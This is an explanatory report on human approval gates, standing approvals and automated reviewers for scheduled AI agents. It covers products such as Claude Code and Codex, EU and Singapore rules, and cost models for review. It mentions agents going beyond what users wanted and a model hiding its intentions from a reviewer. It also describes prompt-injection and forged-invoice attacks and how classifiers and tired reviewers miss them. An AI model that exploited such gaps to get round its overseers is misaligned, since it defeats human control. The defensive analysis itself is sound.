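# Human approval before scheduled or consequential AI agent actions

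## What an approval gate is and when it can act

An approval gate blocks an AI agent's action until a person confirms it. Companies build these gates into programs that send email, change files or spend money on someone's behalf, so a person can stop a mistake before it has effects outside the program. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found mid-task approval in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. How much a gate can stop depends partly on when the person receives the request, because what they know can change over time, and partly on what the program does if nobody answers.

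### Agents, tool calls and gates

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. It usually consists of a large language model joined to ordinary, non-AI software that can run external tools (Michael and Roesner, 2026, *How Agents Ask for Permission*). The model itself only produces text, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software turns that text into action. The software shows the model a list of tools, and the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names one tool and its arguments. The software runs the request and returns the result to the model, which picks its next step. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios about when agents should ask before acting, gives a typical tool call: `remove_file(path="Downloads/preview.png",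 mode="trash")`.

The gate acts after the model writes a call and before the program runs it. Since the program holds the call, the model cannot get past the gate by concluding that the action is fine. Instructing an agent to ask when in doubt is a weaker safeguard. Pochampally gave ten models the same scenarios in two forms, once with a proposed action to judge and once as a task to carry out with tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it had the tools. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

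Few systems send every call to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which the program first blocks whatever a "deny" rule covers, then allows whatever an "allow" rule covers, and sends only the rest to a person. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Some systems replace the human with an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions. This reviewer can stop a bad call, but no person has approved the calls it allows.

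### Deferred, recurring and irreversible actions

A deferred action runs some time after the person asked for it. A recurring action runs many times from one instruction, either on a schedule or whenever some event happens. An action is irreversible if no later step can restore the earlier state.

A single argument in the tool call can determine whether an action is reversible. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, the user asks for a clean-up of generated files. The same request could lead to a thumbnail being moved to the Trash, where it can be restored for 30 days, or being permanently deleted. Other effects cannot be undone because they happen outside the system. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of disclosing information to outsiders, which no compensating step can take back. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the legal position of agents that use people's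 accounts, lists actions that should need a separate confirmation, including irreversible transfers, deletion of important data and legally binding submissions.

Delay causes a different problem, because the facts behind an approval can change before the action runs. Surapani and colleagues call this authorization decay: once-valid authority becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on, so a call that is proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth. By then another agent may have spent the whole budget, an earlier attempt at the same purchase may have gone through, or the owner may have withdrawn permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* lists these cases, and the agent's credential can still look valid in all of them. Software can catch some of these changes without asking anyone, for instance by reserving part of a budget before a purchase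 starts, but it cannot detect that the owner has changed her mind if she has told nobody.

### An agent that pays invoices every Friday

For example, a small firm might use an agent to pay supplier invoices every Friday. About twenty invoices arrive by email during the week. On Friday the agent reads them, compares each with the firm's orders and sends the payments through the bank. The firm's bookkeeper set up the agent and is responsible for approvals. The task is recurring, each payment is deferred (she gave the instruction weeks or months before), and money sent to the wrong account may never be recovered. She could approve at four different moments.

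She can approve when she creates the task. She then knows what the task is for, who the firm's current suppliers are and how much she is willing to let the agent spend in a week, but she hasn't seen any of the invoices it will later pay. Wang and colleagues argue that no user can specify every permission in advance, since new sub-goals come up during the work and outside conditions change. Surapani and colleagues rate up-front approval of a whole tool or account as weaker than even the coarse consent screens of web services, because nobody yet knows which calls will follow. At creation, she can usefully set limits, such as a list of suppliers, a maximum per payment and an end date.

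If her approval at creation covers all the later Fridays, it is a standing approval, meaning one approval that covers many later actions. Clicking a "don't ask again" button also gives a standing approval, usually in the middle of a task that the person wants to get on with. Wang and colleagues observe that such clicks only widen what an agent may do, and they found no principled mechanism for narrowing it again.

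The second opportunity for approval comes before each run, on Friday morning, when the invoices are in the inbox. The bookkeeper can know who is asking for money, whether the balance covers it, and that the firm dropped one of the suppliers on Wednesday. She cannot yet know how the agent will interpret the invoices, because it has not read them. Scheduled runs also start by themselves. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a design for runs that begin with nobody present, when the rules may have changed since the last run. The owner signs a long-lived permission with a scope, a schedule and a hard expiry date, which cannot itself execute anything. Before each run, the system derives from it a short-lived credential tied to the latest version of the owner's written rules. If the bookkeeper took the supplier off the list on Wednesday, Friday's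 run would not pay it, even without her there. If she is in a dispute with the supplier but has not written it down, the run would still pay. The paper presents the design without test results.

A gate before each action gives her the most concrete information. The prompt shows a supplier's name, an amount and an account number, and she can see at once if the amount has an extra zero. But it shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to hers. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file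 is forbidden because of the rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier, and the prompt does not show that step.

The Friday agent could go wrong in the same way. On Tuesday an email arrives, supposedly from a regular supplier, with new bank details, and the agent updates its records. On Friday the prompt shows the right supplier, the right amount and an account number that matches the updated records. The bookkeeper can catch the problem only if she remembers the old number or the prompt includes the history. Reading the history takes longer. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a plain prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of earlier steps. At those speeds, twenty invoices would take her about five minutes with plain prompts and about thirteen with full logs.

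The last moment is when permission expires, say after six months. A standing approval then needs a new human decision, called re-authorization, to continue. By then there is a record of 26 Fridays, so the bookkeeper can know what she couldn't earlier, including how much went to whom, which payments were wrong, and whether the firm still wants the task done this way. Re-authorization comes too late to stop payments already made, such as one for a false invoice in week three. And if the screen shows her only a "Renew" button, she knows little more than she did when the task was created.

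### What happens when nobody answers

With an approval gate in the strict sense, the action does not run if nobody responds. Security engineers call the general principle "failing closed". For long tasks, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes an agent that pauses, notifies the person by email or chat, and resumes on approval.

When a permission reaches its end date, the system needs a rule for what happens if the person does nothing. A lapse default ends the permission, while an auto-renew default continues it. Suppose 100 firms use the same invoice agent and their bookkeepers all get the same renewal email. Thirty answer yes, ten answer no, and sixty never open it. Under a lapse default, 30 agents keep running, compared with 90 under an auto-renew default. Because the default can change the outcome this much, it deserves as much care as the wording of the question. Under auto-renew,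 the sixty firms that never opened the email have not re-authorized the agent, even if the settings page labels the renewal a re-authorization.

Neither default suits every case, because a lapse can leave suppliers unpaid when someone is on holiday, and automatic renewal can keep money flowing on an instruction that perhaps nobody would give today. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026) framework, which is not about AI, uses both defaults for recurring payments by card, wallet or the country's instant-payment system. The customer registers a payment mandate with an extra authentication step, and every mandate states how long it is valid. At least 24 hours before each debit, the card issuer or payment provider must send a notice with the merchant's name, the amount and the date. If the customer doesn't respond, a debit of up to 15,000 rupees goes through, but a larger one does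 not, because the customer must authenticate it again. The limit is 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills. Payments up to the limit therefore have a notice but no gate, and opting out of one requires authentication, which makes refusing more work than ignoring the notice.

Asking for approval more often may not fix stale permission. Surapani and colleagues warn that too much re-authorization wears people out and pushes them towards broad "remember my approval" grants, which are another form of standing approval.

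### Fatigue, rubber-stamping and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Showing it requires comparing the same person at, for example, the fifth request and the five-hundredth. Rubber-stamping is approving a request without judging its content. It is a single act, so it can happen with the very first request if the reviewer is in a hurry. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. A bookkeeper with this bias may be alert and read every line, but still approve a changed account number because she treats the agent's label, "matches supplier record", as a check.

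The distinction matters because fewer prompts may help a tired reviewer but would not help one who believes the machine. The three are easy to confuse from outside. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted that they became less careful over the months. They clicked past prompts they recognised and sometimes did not review at all when a deadline was near. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and so does not show growing trust.

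Regulators use two of these ideas. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can stay aware of automation bias, which it describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), contrasts a "rubber stamp" with a person who has the authority, discretion and competence to alter a decision before it takes effect. The ICO's use of "rubber stamp" is broader than the behaviour defined above. A bookkeeper who carefully reads every invoice but has no power to refuse one would fail the ICO's test.

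### Why a high approval rate proves little

A gate's catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer rejects, and its false rejection rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer rejects. The approval rate is the share of all requests, harmful or harmless, that the reviewer approves. It is easy to count, and people who want to know whether a gate works will probably look at it first, but it is a very poor guide to the catch rate.

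The bookkeeper gets twenty invoices a week, or about 1,040 payment requests a year. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, she gets roughly one harmful request a year. The table is based on 10,000 hypothetical requests, about ten years' worth, of which 10 are harmful and 9,990 are harmless.

| Reviewer | Harmful rejected (of 10) | Harmless rejected (of 9,990) | Approved in all | Approval rate | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
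|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 10 | 0 | 9,990 | 99.90% | 100% | 0% |
| Catches half | 5 | 0 | 9,995 | 99.95% | 50% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects only the wrong ones | 0 | 200 | 9,800 | 98.00% | 0% | 2% |

A perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, a tenth of a point less than someone who never looks. The reviewer with the lowest approval rate, who might seem the strictest, catches nothing. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then

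approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

When *p* is 0.001, raising *c* from zero to one changes the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points, while a false rejection rate of 2% changes it by 2. So when harm is rare, the approval rate mostly measures how often people reject harmless requests.

The same formula explains why approval rates from experiments and ordinary use can't be compared directly. With a plain prompt, participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved 110 of 120 harmless requests and 66 of 120 harmful ones, for an overall approval rate of 73% and a catch rate of 45%. Half of the requests were harmful by design. If people with the same habits faced 1 harmful request in 1,000, they would approve about 92% of all requests and still miss more than half of the harmful ones.

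A high approval rate is therefore consistent with both excellent review and no review, and telling them apart takes other evidence. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes British guidance concerned with reviewers who both routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that where approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its settings indicate. Its list of evidence includes how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and the results of planted tests, in which the reviewer receives a materially wrong proposal and the system blocks the action before it has any effect. Planting one incorrect invoice a month would give the bookkeeper twelve chances a year to catch an error, compared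 with about one from real invoices, though she might check more carefully once she knew about the tests.

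## What current products and rules require

For most scheduled agents, a person approves the task once, when creating it. The agent then runs under saved permission settings, an automated reviewer, or a sandbox that limits the files and networks it can reach. Of the schedulers in Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT, only one ends every recurring task after a fixed time, and none of the makers describes a review that a task must pass to continue. European law and Singapore's official guidance cover the person who reviews in more detail than they cover renewing approval.

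### Claude Code's three schedulers

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can schedule work to run inside an open session, on the user's computer through a desktop app, or on Anthropic's servers.

Inside a session, the `/loop` command repeats a prompt, for instance to check every five minutes whether a software release has finished. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, a recurring task of this kind expires seven days after it is created. It runs one last time and then deletes itself, which "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". Because the task lapses by default, a user who wants it to last longer has to cancel it and create it again before the deadline, and Anthropic mentions no reminder.

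A loop that fires every five minutes could run 2,016 times in the seven days before it expires, and one that fires every minute, the shortest interval allowed, could run 10,080 times, provided the session stays open and idle. The bookkeeper's Friday payments would run once or twice. Expiry ends only the schedule. A loop inherits its permissions from the session, and any "don't ask again" rule that the user saved in a settings file stays there after the loop expires.

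If the user types `/loop` with no prompt, Claude works through built-in maintenance jobs, such as continuing unfinished work and answering comments on a proposed code change. It may push code or delete things only to continue something that the conversation already authorized. This limit seems to be an instruction to the model, which would make it weaker than an approval gate. It also allows Claude to delete something on Friday based on a remark made on Monday.

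Desktop tasks run on the user's own machine while the app is open, and each has its own permission mode. A run that reaches a permission prompt stalls until the user finds the session and answers. Since the app skips a run while the previous one is still in progress, one unanswered prompt may hold up later runs as well. To avoid stalls, Anthropic recommends starting the task by hand right after creating it, watching for prompts and choosing "always allow" for each. This lets the user see real actions before approving them, which is better than approving a description, but she sees only one day's actions and is approving them to stop the prompts.

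Each "always allow" is a standing approval with no stated expiry. The task's page lists these approvals, and the user can revoke them there if she remembers to check. Some tools from outside services are marked as requiring a prompt on every call, so she cannot pre-approve them.

Desktop tasks can also run late. If the computer slept through several scheduled times, the app looks back up to seven days and starts one catch-up run for the most recent time it missed. Anthropic warns that a task set for 9am might run at 11pm, and suggests writing a cut-off time into the prompt.

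Cloud tasks, which Anthropic used to call routines, keep running when the user's computer is off. Each task saves a prompt, one or more code repositories and a set of connectors, which are links to services such as Slack or an issue tracker. The creation form includes every connector on the user's account unless she removes it, and the agent can both read from and write to those services. Someone who connected her email for another purpose may therefore give a nightly code check access to it by leaving the default settings unchanged. Anything the task does through these services appears under her name.

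Anthropic gives no expiry for recurring cloud tasks, which can run as often as once an hour. A task does skip its runs if the connection to GitHub, the code-hosting site, is missing when they are due. If the user reconnects within 72 hours, the task resumes automatically. After 72 hours, it turns off and the user has to turn it back on. Turning it back on is a kind of re-authorization, but a broken login triggers it, so a task with a login that keeps working could run for years without one.

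The list of past runs also does not reliably show problems. A run is marked "Succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure, even if requests were blocked or Claude could not complete some of the work. Those details appear in the transcript, which the user has to open.

### Why a saved prompt does not count as consent

When a cloud task starts, Claude receives the saved prompt as its assignment and carries it out. But Anthropic states that this prompt is not live user input and cannot count as approval for anything during the run. The trigger proves only that an authorized session on the account saved the text earlier.

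Suppose a nightly task has the prompt "Delete branches we no longer need. I approve all deletions." (A branch is a separate line of work on the same code.) The first sentence defines the task, but the second does not count as consent. The same words typed during a live session might count, since the user would be present and could know which branches her colleagues were still using. The rule directly addresses what Surapani and colleagues call authorization decay. It stops a person from using a sentence written in March to approve every nightly run until December.

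The rule matters more because Claude Code's automated reviewer checks the user's messages for consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger, such as overwriting a project's shared history, but treated a vague request like "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission. A saved prompt full of blanket approvals would create many more chances for that mistake.

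Although the prompt does not count as consent, the run does not necessarily ask a person for approval. A new cloud run starts in auto mode, where an automated reviewer that Anthropic calls a classifier decides on actions that would otherwise wait for the user. The run stops for a human answer in a few cases, mainly when an action matches an "ask" rule or when the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent. The approval request then waits in the run's session until someone opens it and answers. If auto mode is unavailable, for example because an organization has turned it off, the run keeps the permission mode it launched in.

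The comparison table in *Run prompts on a schedule* still lists cloud tasks as having no permission prompts. The newer cloud documentation, from November 2026, corrects this. A user who wants to see every outgoing message before it is sent has to write an "ask" rule for this, because the default settings don't prompt her.

Text from other programs has even less authority than the saved prompt. A monitoring system can start a cloud task and send an error report with the request. Claude receives the report labeled as untrusted data and ignores any instructions in it unless the saved prompt includes an instruction to follow them. Someone who stole the access token could start the task and send text, but Claude would not receive the text as a command from the owner.

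### Codex automations rely on the sandbox

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls on Codex, the company's programming agent: a sandbox that the operating system enforces, and an approval policy that determines when Codex must stop and ask. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, as of May 2026, scheduled tasks run with the approval policy set to "never" if the user's organization allows it, so Codex does not stop to ask. If administrators forbid that setting, the automation uses the approval behaviour of the mode the user selected.

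With approvals off, what an automation can do depends on the sandbox setting. In read-only mode, Codex cannot change files, use the network or operate other apps. In workspace-write mode, it can change files inside the project folder, but it cannot access the network or anything outside the folder unless the user has written a rule allowing particular commands. With full access, it can do all of these things without asking. OpenAI warns that unattended runs with full access carry elevated risk, and recommends workspace-write with narrow rules instead.

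Unlike a tired reviewer, a sandbox blocks the five-hundredth attempt as reliably as the first. But it allows or blocks actions based on the access they need, regardless of whether they are right. If the bookkeeper ran her Friday payments in a sandbox with no network access, they would all fail, including the genuine ones. If she then allowed access to the bank, a payment to a fraudster would go through as easily as one to a supplier.

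Codex also has an automated reviewer, but it examines only requests that would otherwise go to a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, there is nothing to review under the "never" policy. So an ordinary Codex automation runs without human or automated review, whereas a Claude cloud task normally has automated review.

Users instead review the work before scheduling it and after it runs. OpenAI advises them to test the prompt manually before scheduling it, check that the resulting changes are easy to review, and look over the first few outputs. Codex puts later runs with findings in an inbox and archives the rest. A user who notices a bad file edit in time can correct it, but checking the inbox after a run cannot prevent an irreversible action.

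### ChatGPT and a developer framework

ChatGPT can run a task at a set time or in response to an event such as a new email. According to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, an action that sends a message or changes outside data may require approval. If it does, the task pauses until the user reviews the action. This is an approval gate in the strict sense, though whether approval is required depends largely on the app and the user's settings.

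Those settings can remove most of the approval requests. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the choices an approval card may show: deny, allow once, allow low-risk actions, or always allow. The low-risk option approves the current action and future low-risk actions through the same connected account, while riskier ones may still need confirmation or fail. If ChatGPT classifies the risks correctly, this option is safer than "always allow". Users will feel strong pressure to choose one of these two standing approvals, because event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour across a user's account, and few people would want to answer that many cards.

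OpenAI also states that inactive tasks may pause automatically, but it does not define inactivity or give a period, so users cannot rely on this as an expiry date. Such a pause does at least stop a task by default. By contrast, connecting a financial account in ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update task that continues until the user pauses or deletes it. A weekly summary is fairly harmless, but the user neither set up the task nor approved its schedule.

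Sharing a task does not transfer the user's approvals or credentials. The recipient has to schedule a separate copy, which uses the recipient's own connections and permissions.

Companies that build their own agents can choose which actions need human approval. LangChain, a software framework for building agents, lets a developer name the tools whose calls require a decision. When the model calls one of them, the program pauses until a person approves, edits or rejects the call. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service can ask for a simple confirmation or let the person change the parameters or add information before the agent continues. Editing suits the invoice case because a bookkeeper who spots an extra zero can correct the amount without stopping the payment run. In both systems, the agent resumes only after an explicit decision. The developer must also decide what the reviewer will see and how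 long a request may wait.

### From human prompts to automated reviewers

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that from August 14 new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. Enterprise customers and customers using Claude through cloud providers kept the approval prompts for the time being. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would start to get the new default the following week.

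Anthropic argued that people approve almost every approval prompt, often by reflex, and that auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

In auto mode, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), requests to websites and calls to outside services. A fast first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, then a slower pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The full process had a false rejection rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic has since strengthened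 the classifier. In later tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but those attacks differ too much from the 52 real cases for a direct comparison.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. Anthropic accepts that the classifier therefore lacks some useful context. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

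Auto mode also suspends broad standing approvals, such as saved rules that let any command in a programming language like Python run without a prompt. Many users have saved such rules, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force, and the broad ones apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. This is a partial exception to Wang and colleagues' observation that "don't ask again" clicks only ever widen an agent's permissions.

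When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. If it is running without an interface for asking, it exits.

This fallback responds to an agent that repeatedly attempts actions the classifier blocks. Harmless work would seldom trigger it, because at a false rejection rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before it collected twenty blocks. But an action that the classifier wrongly allows does not count towards either limit. If an agent makes three dangerous attempts, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one succeeds 43% of the time before any person sees a prompt. Attempts within one session probably resemble each other, so the true figure could be different. Whatever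 the figure, the fallback cannot replace a gate on an action that does damage the first time it runs.

OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026, but as an option alongside the existing modes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Without the reviewer, the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

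The Codex reviewer reads more than Anthropic's classifier does, including tool call results and the agent's visible updates. This lets it check where a job number came from, but also exposes it to any hostile text in those results. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they caution that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. Codex aborts a turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the turn's last fifty reviews.

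According to OpenAI, a Codex user can override a denial by selecting the denied action from a list and approving one retry of exactly that action. The reviewer then assesses the retry, taking the user's approval into account, but may still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial. Because the approval covers only one retry in the same context, it cannot become outdated the way a standing approval can.

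### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that edits code or pays a firm's invoices would normally fall outside it. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

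None of this is a general requirement for approval gates. A person who watches a system and can stop it may satisfy Article 14, even if the system never waits for approval. The Article does require something close to a gate for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by face. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, border and asylum uses.

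Article 14 also requires little on automation bias. It does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch, or require anyone to test them with planted false cases. A provider could plausibly argue that a clear warning and some training are enough, though regulators may come to expect more. Article 14 also sets no period after which an approval lapses and no interval at which a person must review it.

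It also does not bind anyone yet. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

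### Singapore's guidance on agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, last updated in June), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organizations to require human approval at important points in an agent's work. It lists high-stakes decisions, behaviour outside the normal pattern, and irreversible actions such as deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Users may add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

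The guidance is more specific than Article 14 about what the reviewer should see and do. Requests should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. For a high-risk action, the organization can require the reviewer to write a justification before deciding. It should train reviewers to recognise common agent failures and make sure they know the subject, since a person who cannot program cannot judge an agent's code. Short requests are sensible in most cases, but they can leave out the evidence of an attack that builds up over several steps. A reviewer who saw only a short prompt would miss the bookkeeper's forged bank details, because the evidence is in Tuesday's email.

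IMDA also recommends auditing reviewers regularly. It says organizations should track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and should look for individuals whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. IMDA suggests that a low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, though even a perfect reviewer will reject few actions when harm is rare.

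Under the guidance, a system should deny an action by default if it can't reach a human supervisor. The guidance treats automated monitoring, including agents that monitor other agents, as a complement to human oversight. Auto mode in a cloud task fits this advice poorly because a classifier can approve an outgoing message without human involvement. An organization that wants to follow the guidance could add "ask" rules for messages and payments, but some nightly runs would then still be waiting for approval in the morning.

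The chapter on human oversight calls for audits of approvals but sets no deadline for renewing them. Two of the company practices that IMDA presents as examples do include renewal. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, an approval to edit files lasts for one session only. An approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or a command, which is odd, since shell commands can do more damage than edits. Tencent partly compensates by checking later commands. If a user has approved fetching a web page and the agent then proposes the same command with an instruction to write a file appended, CodeBuddy can require a new approval.

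Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, comes closest to required re-authorization. It uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a signed digital authorization that names the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Special hardware checks every action against these terms and blocks any that fall outside them. Each authorization covers only one cycle, so the director has to state the ceiling again every month. She could still copy last month's figures without thinking, but a mistake carries over only if she repeats it, and the agent has no authority to pay anyone if she does nothing.

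### Approval, silence and expiry by product

"None stated" in the table means that the maker's documentation gives no expiry.

| Product | Moment of approval | What silence does | Whether permission expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code session loop | At creation; during runs, according to the session's settings | Leaves any prompt waiting; the schedule still ends after seven days | Schedule: after seven days and one last run. Saved permission rules: none stated |
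| Claude Code desktop task | At creation, and at any prompt during a run; "always allow" covers later runs | Stalls the run | None stated; the user can revoke saved approvals |
| Claude Code cloud task | At creation; during runs, mainly for "ask" rules or after repeated blocks | Leaves any prompt waiting; where there is no prompt, the classifier decides | None stated; the task turns off after 72 hours without a GitHub connection it needs |
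| Codex automation | At creation; none during runs where the organization allows approvals off | Changes nothing, as there is no question; the sandbox sets the limits | None stated |
| ChatGPT scheduled task | At creation, and before some actions that send messages or change outside data | Pauses the task if it needs an approval | No fixed period; inactive tasks may pause |
| LangChain approval function | Before each call to a tool the developer has chosen | Keeps the run paused | Each decision covers one call; the developer sets any time limit |

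## Models of when asking a person is worth the cost

Every approval request takes somebody's time, and most requests are for harmless actions. Whether requiring approval is still worthwhile depends on how often the requested actions are harmful, how often reviewers catch the harmful ones, and how much damage the missed ones do. Researchers have built several models from these quantities. Few of the numbers in them come from observing real reviewers, so the models are better at showing which quantity matters most than at predicting how much harm an approval requirement will prevent.

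### The value of one gate

A gate prevents a loss only when a request is harmful and the reviewer rejects it. With *p* again the share of harmful requests and *c* the catch rate, the average benefit of a prompt is *pcL*, where *L* is the loss from one harmful action. The costs are the reviewer's time, *t*, and the false rejection rate *f* times the cost *d* of each wrong rejection. The gate pays when

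*pcL* > *t* + (1 − *p*)*fd*.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a harmful action costs $50,000. Without an approval gate, the average loss is $50 per request, and a perfect reviewer would save all of it. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer would save $6.80 per request at the overall rate and $2.50 at the 5% rate.

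In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants shown a plain prompt took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide, which costs about 27 cents for someone who earns $60 an hour. If each wrong rejection takes $10 worth of work to sort out, the participants' false rejection rate of 8.3% adds 83 cents, three times the cost of the review. The total is about $1.10 per prompt, so the gate saves more than it costs even at a catch rate of 5%.

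Review costs more than it saves when the stakes are lower. If a harmful action costs $5,000, a catch rate of 13.6% is worth 68 cents per prompt and a rate of 5% is worth 25 cents, both less than the $1.10 cost of review. A bookkeeper who pays $5,000 invoices would need to catch at least 22% of the false ones to justify reading them all. The same inequality applies to a renewal question, which spreads the reviewer's time over months of runs, but its value also depends on how many people never answer it.

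*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a simpler version of this rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than the cost of review divided by the loss. If a review costs $1 and an error loses $50,000, that threshold is 2 in 100,000. The proof leaves out errors that the reviewer introduces, which matter more as the software improves. A reviewer who mistypes two account numbers per 1,000 while checking an agent that gets one per 1,000 wrong would do more harm than good, even if her time were free.

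Accounting for a reviewer's mistakes also changes the advice in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book that compares the cost of a review with the expected harm from an unreviewed action. If the harm is greater, the book recommends reviewing every action. If it is smaller, reviewing some actions may still be worthwhile, because errors in unreviewed actions can spread into later ones. In one example, the harm is a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. However, the book's formula does not account for errors that reviewers miss. At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing an isolated action is worthwhile only if the expected harm is more than seven times the cost of the review. At 5%, the harm must be more than twenty times the cost.

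The benefit of a review depends on what the reviewer can catch, so the riskiest request is not always the best one to show her. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes this point about queues of AI-generated answers. Suppose one invoice has a 2% chance of carrying a forged account number that matches the firm's altered records, and the bookkeeper would spot the forgery 5% of the time. Another has a 0.5% chance of an extra zero, which she would spot 90% of the time. If the losses are equal, checking the second invoice prevents 4.5 times as much loss on average, even though it is only a quarter as likely to be wrong.

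### A busy reviewer has reason to check less

These calculations price a reviewer's minute at her wage. If other requests are waiting, a minute on one of them also delays the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out how a rational reviewer would respond when AI drafts pile up for checking. She should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

cost of a minute's attention ÷ (loss from a missed error × rate at which checking removes risk).

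For example, suppose each minute of checking removes about 63% of the remaining risk, which makes the rate 1. Take the same $50,000 loss and 1-in-1,000 chance of harm. If a minute of attention costs $1, the reviewer should spend nearly four minutes on the request. If the queue raises the cost to $10 a minute, she should spend about a minute and a half. At $60 a minute, the threshold rises to 1.2 in 1,000, above the request's chance of harm, so she should not look at all, even though her checking is as effective as before.

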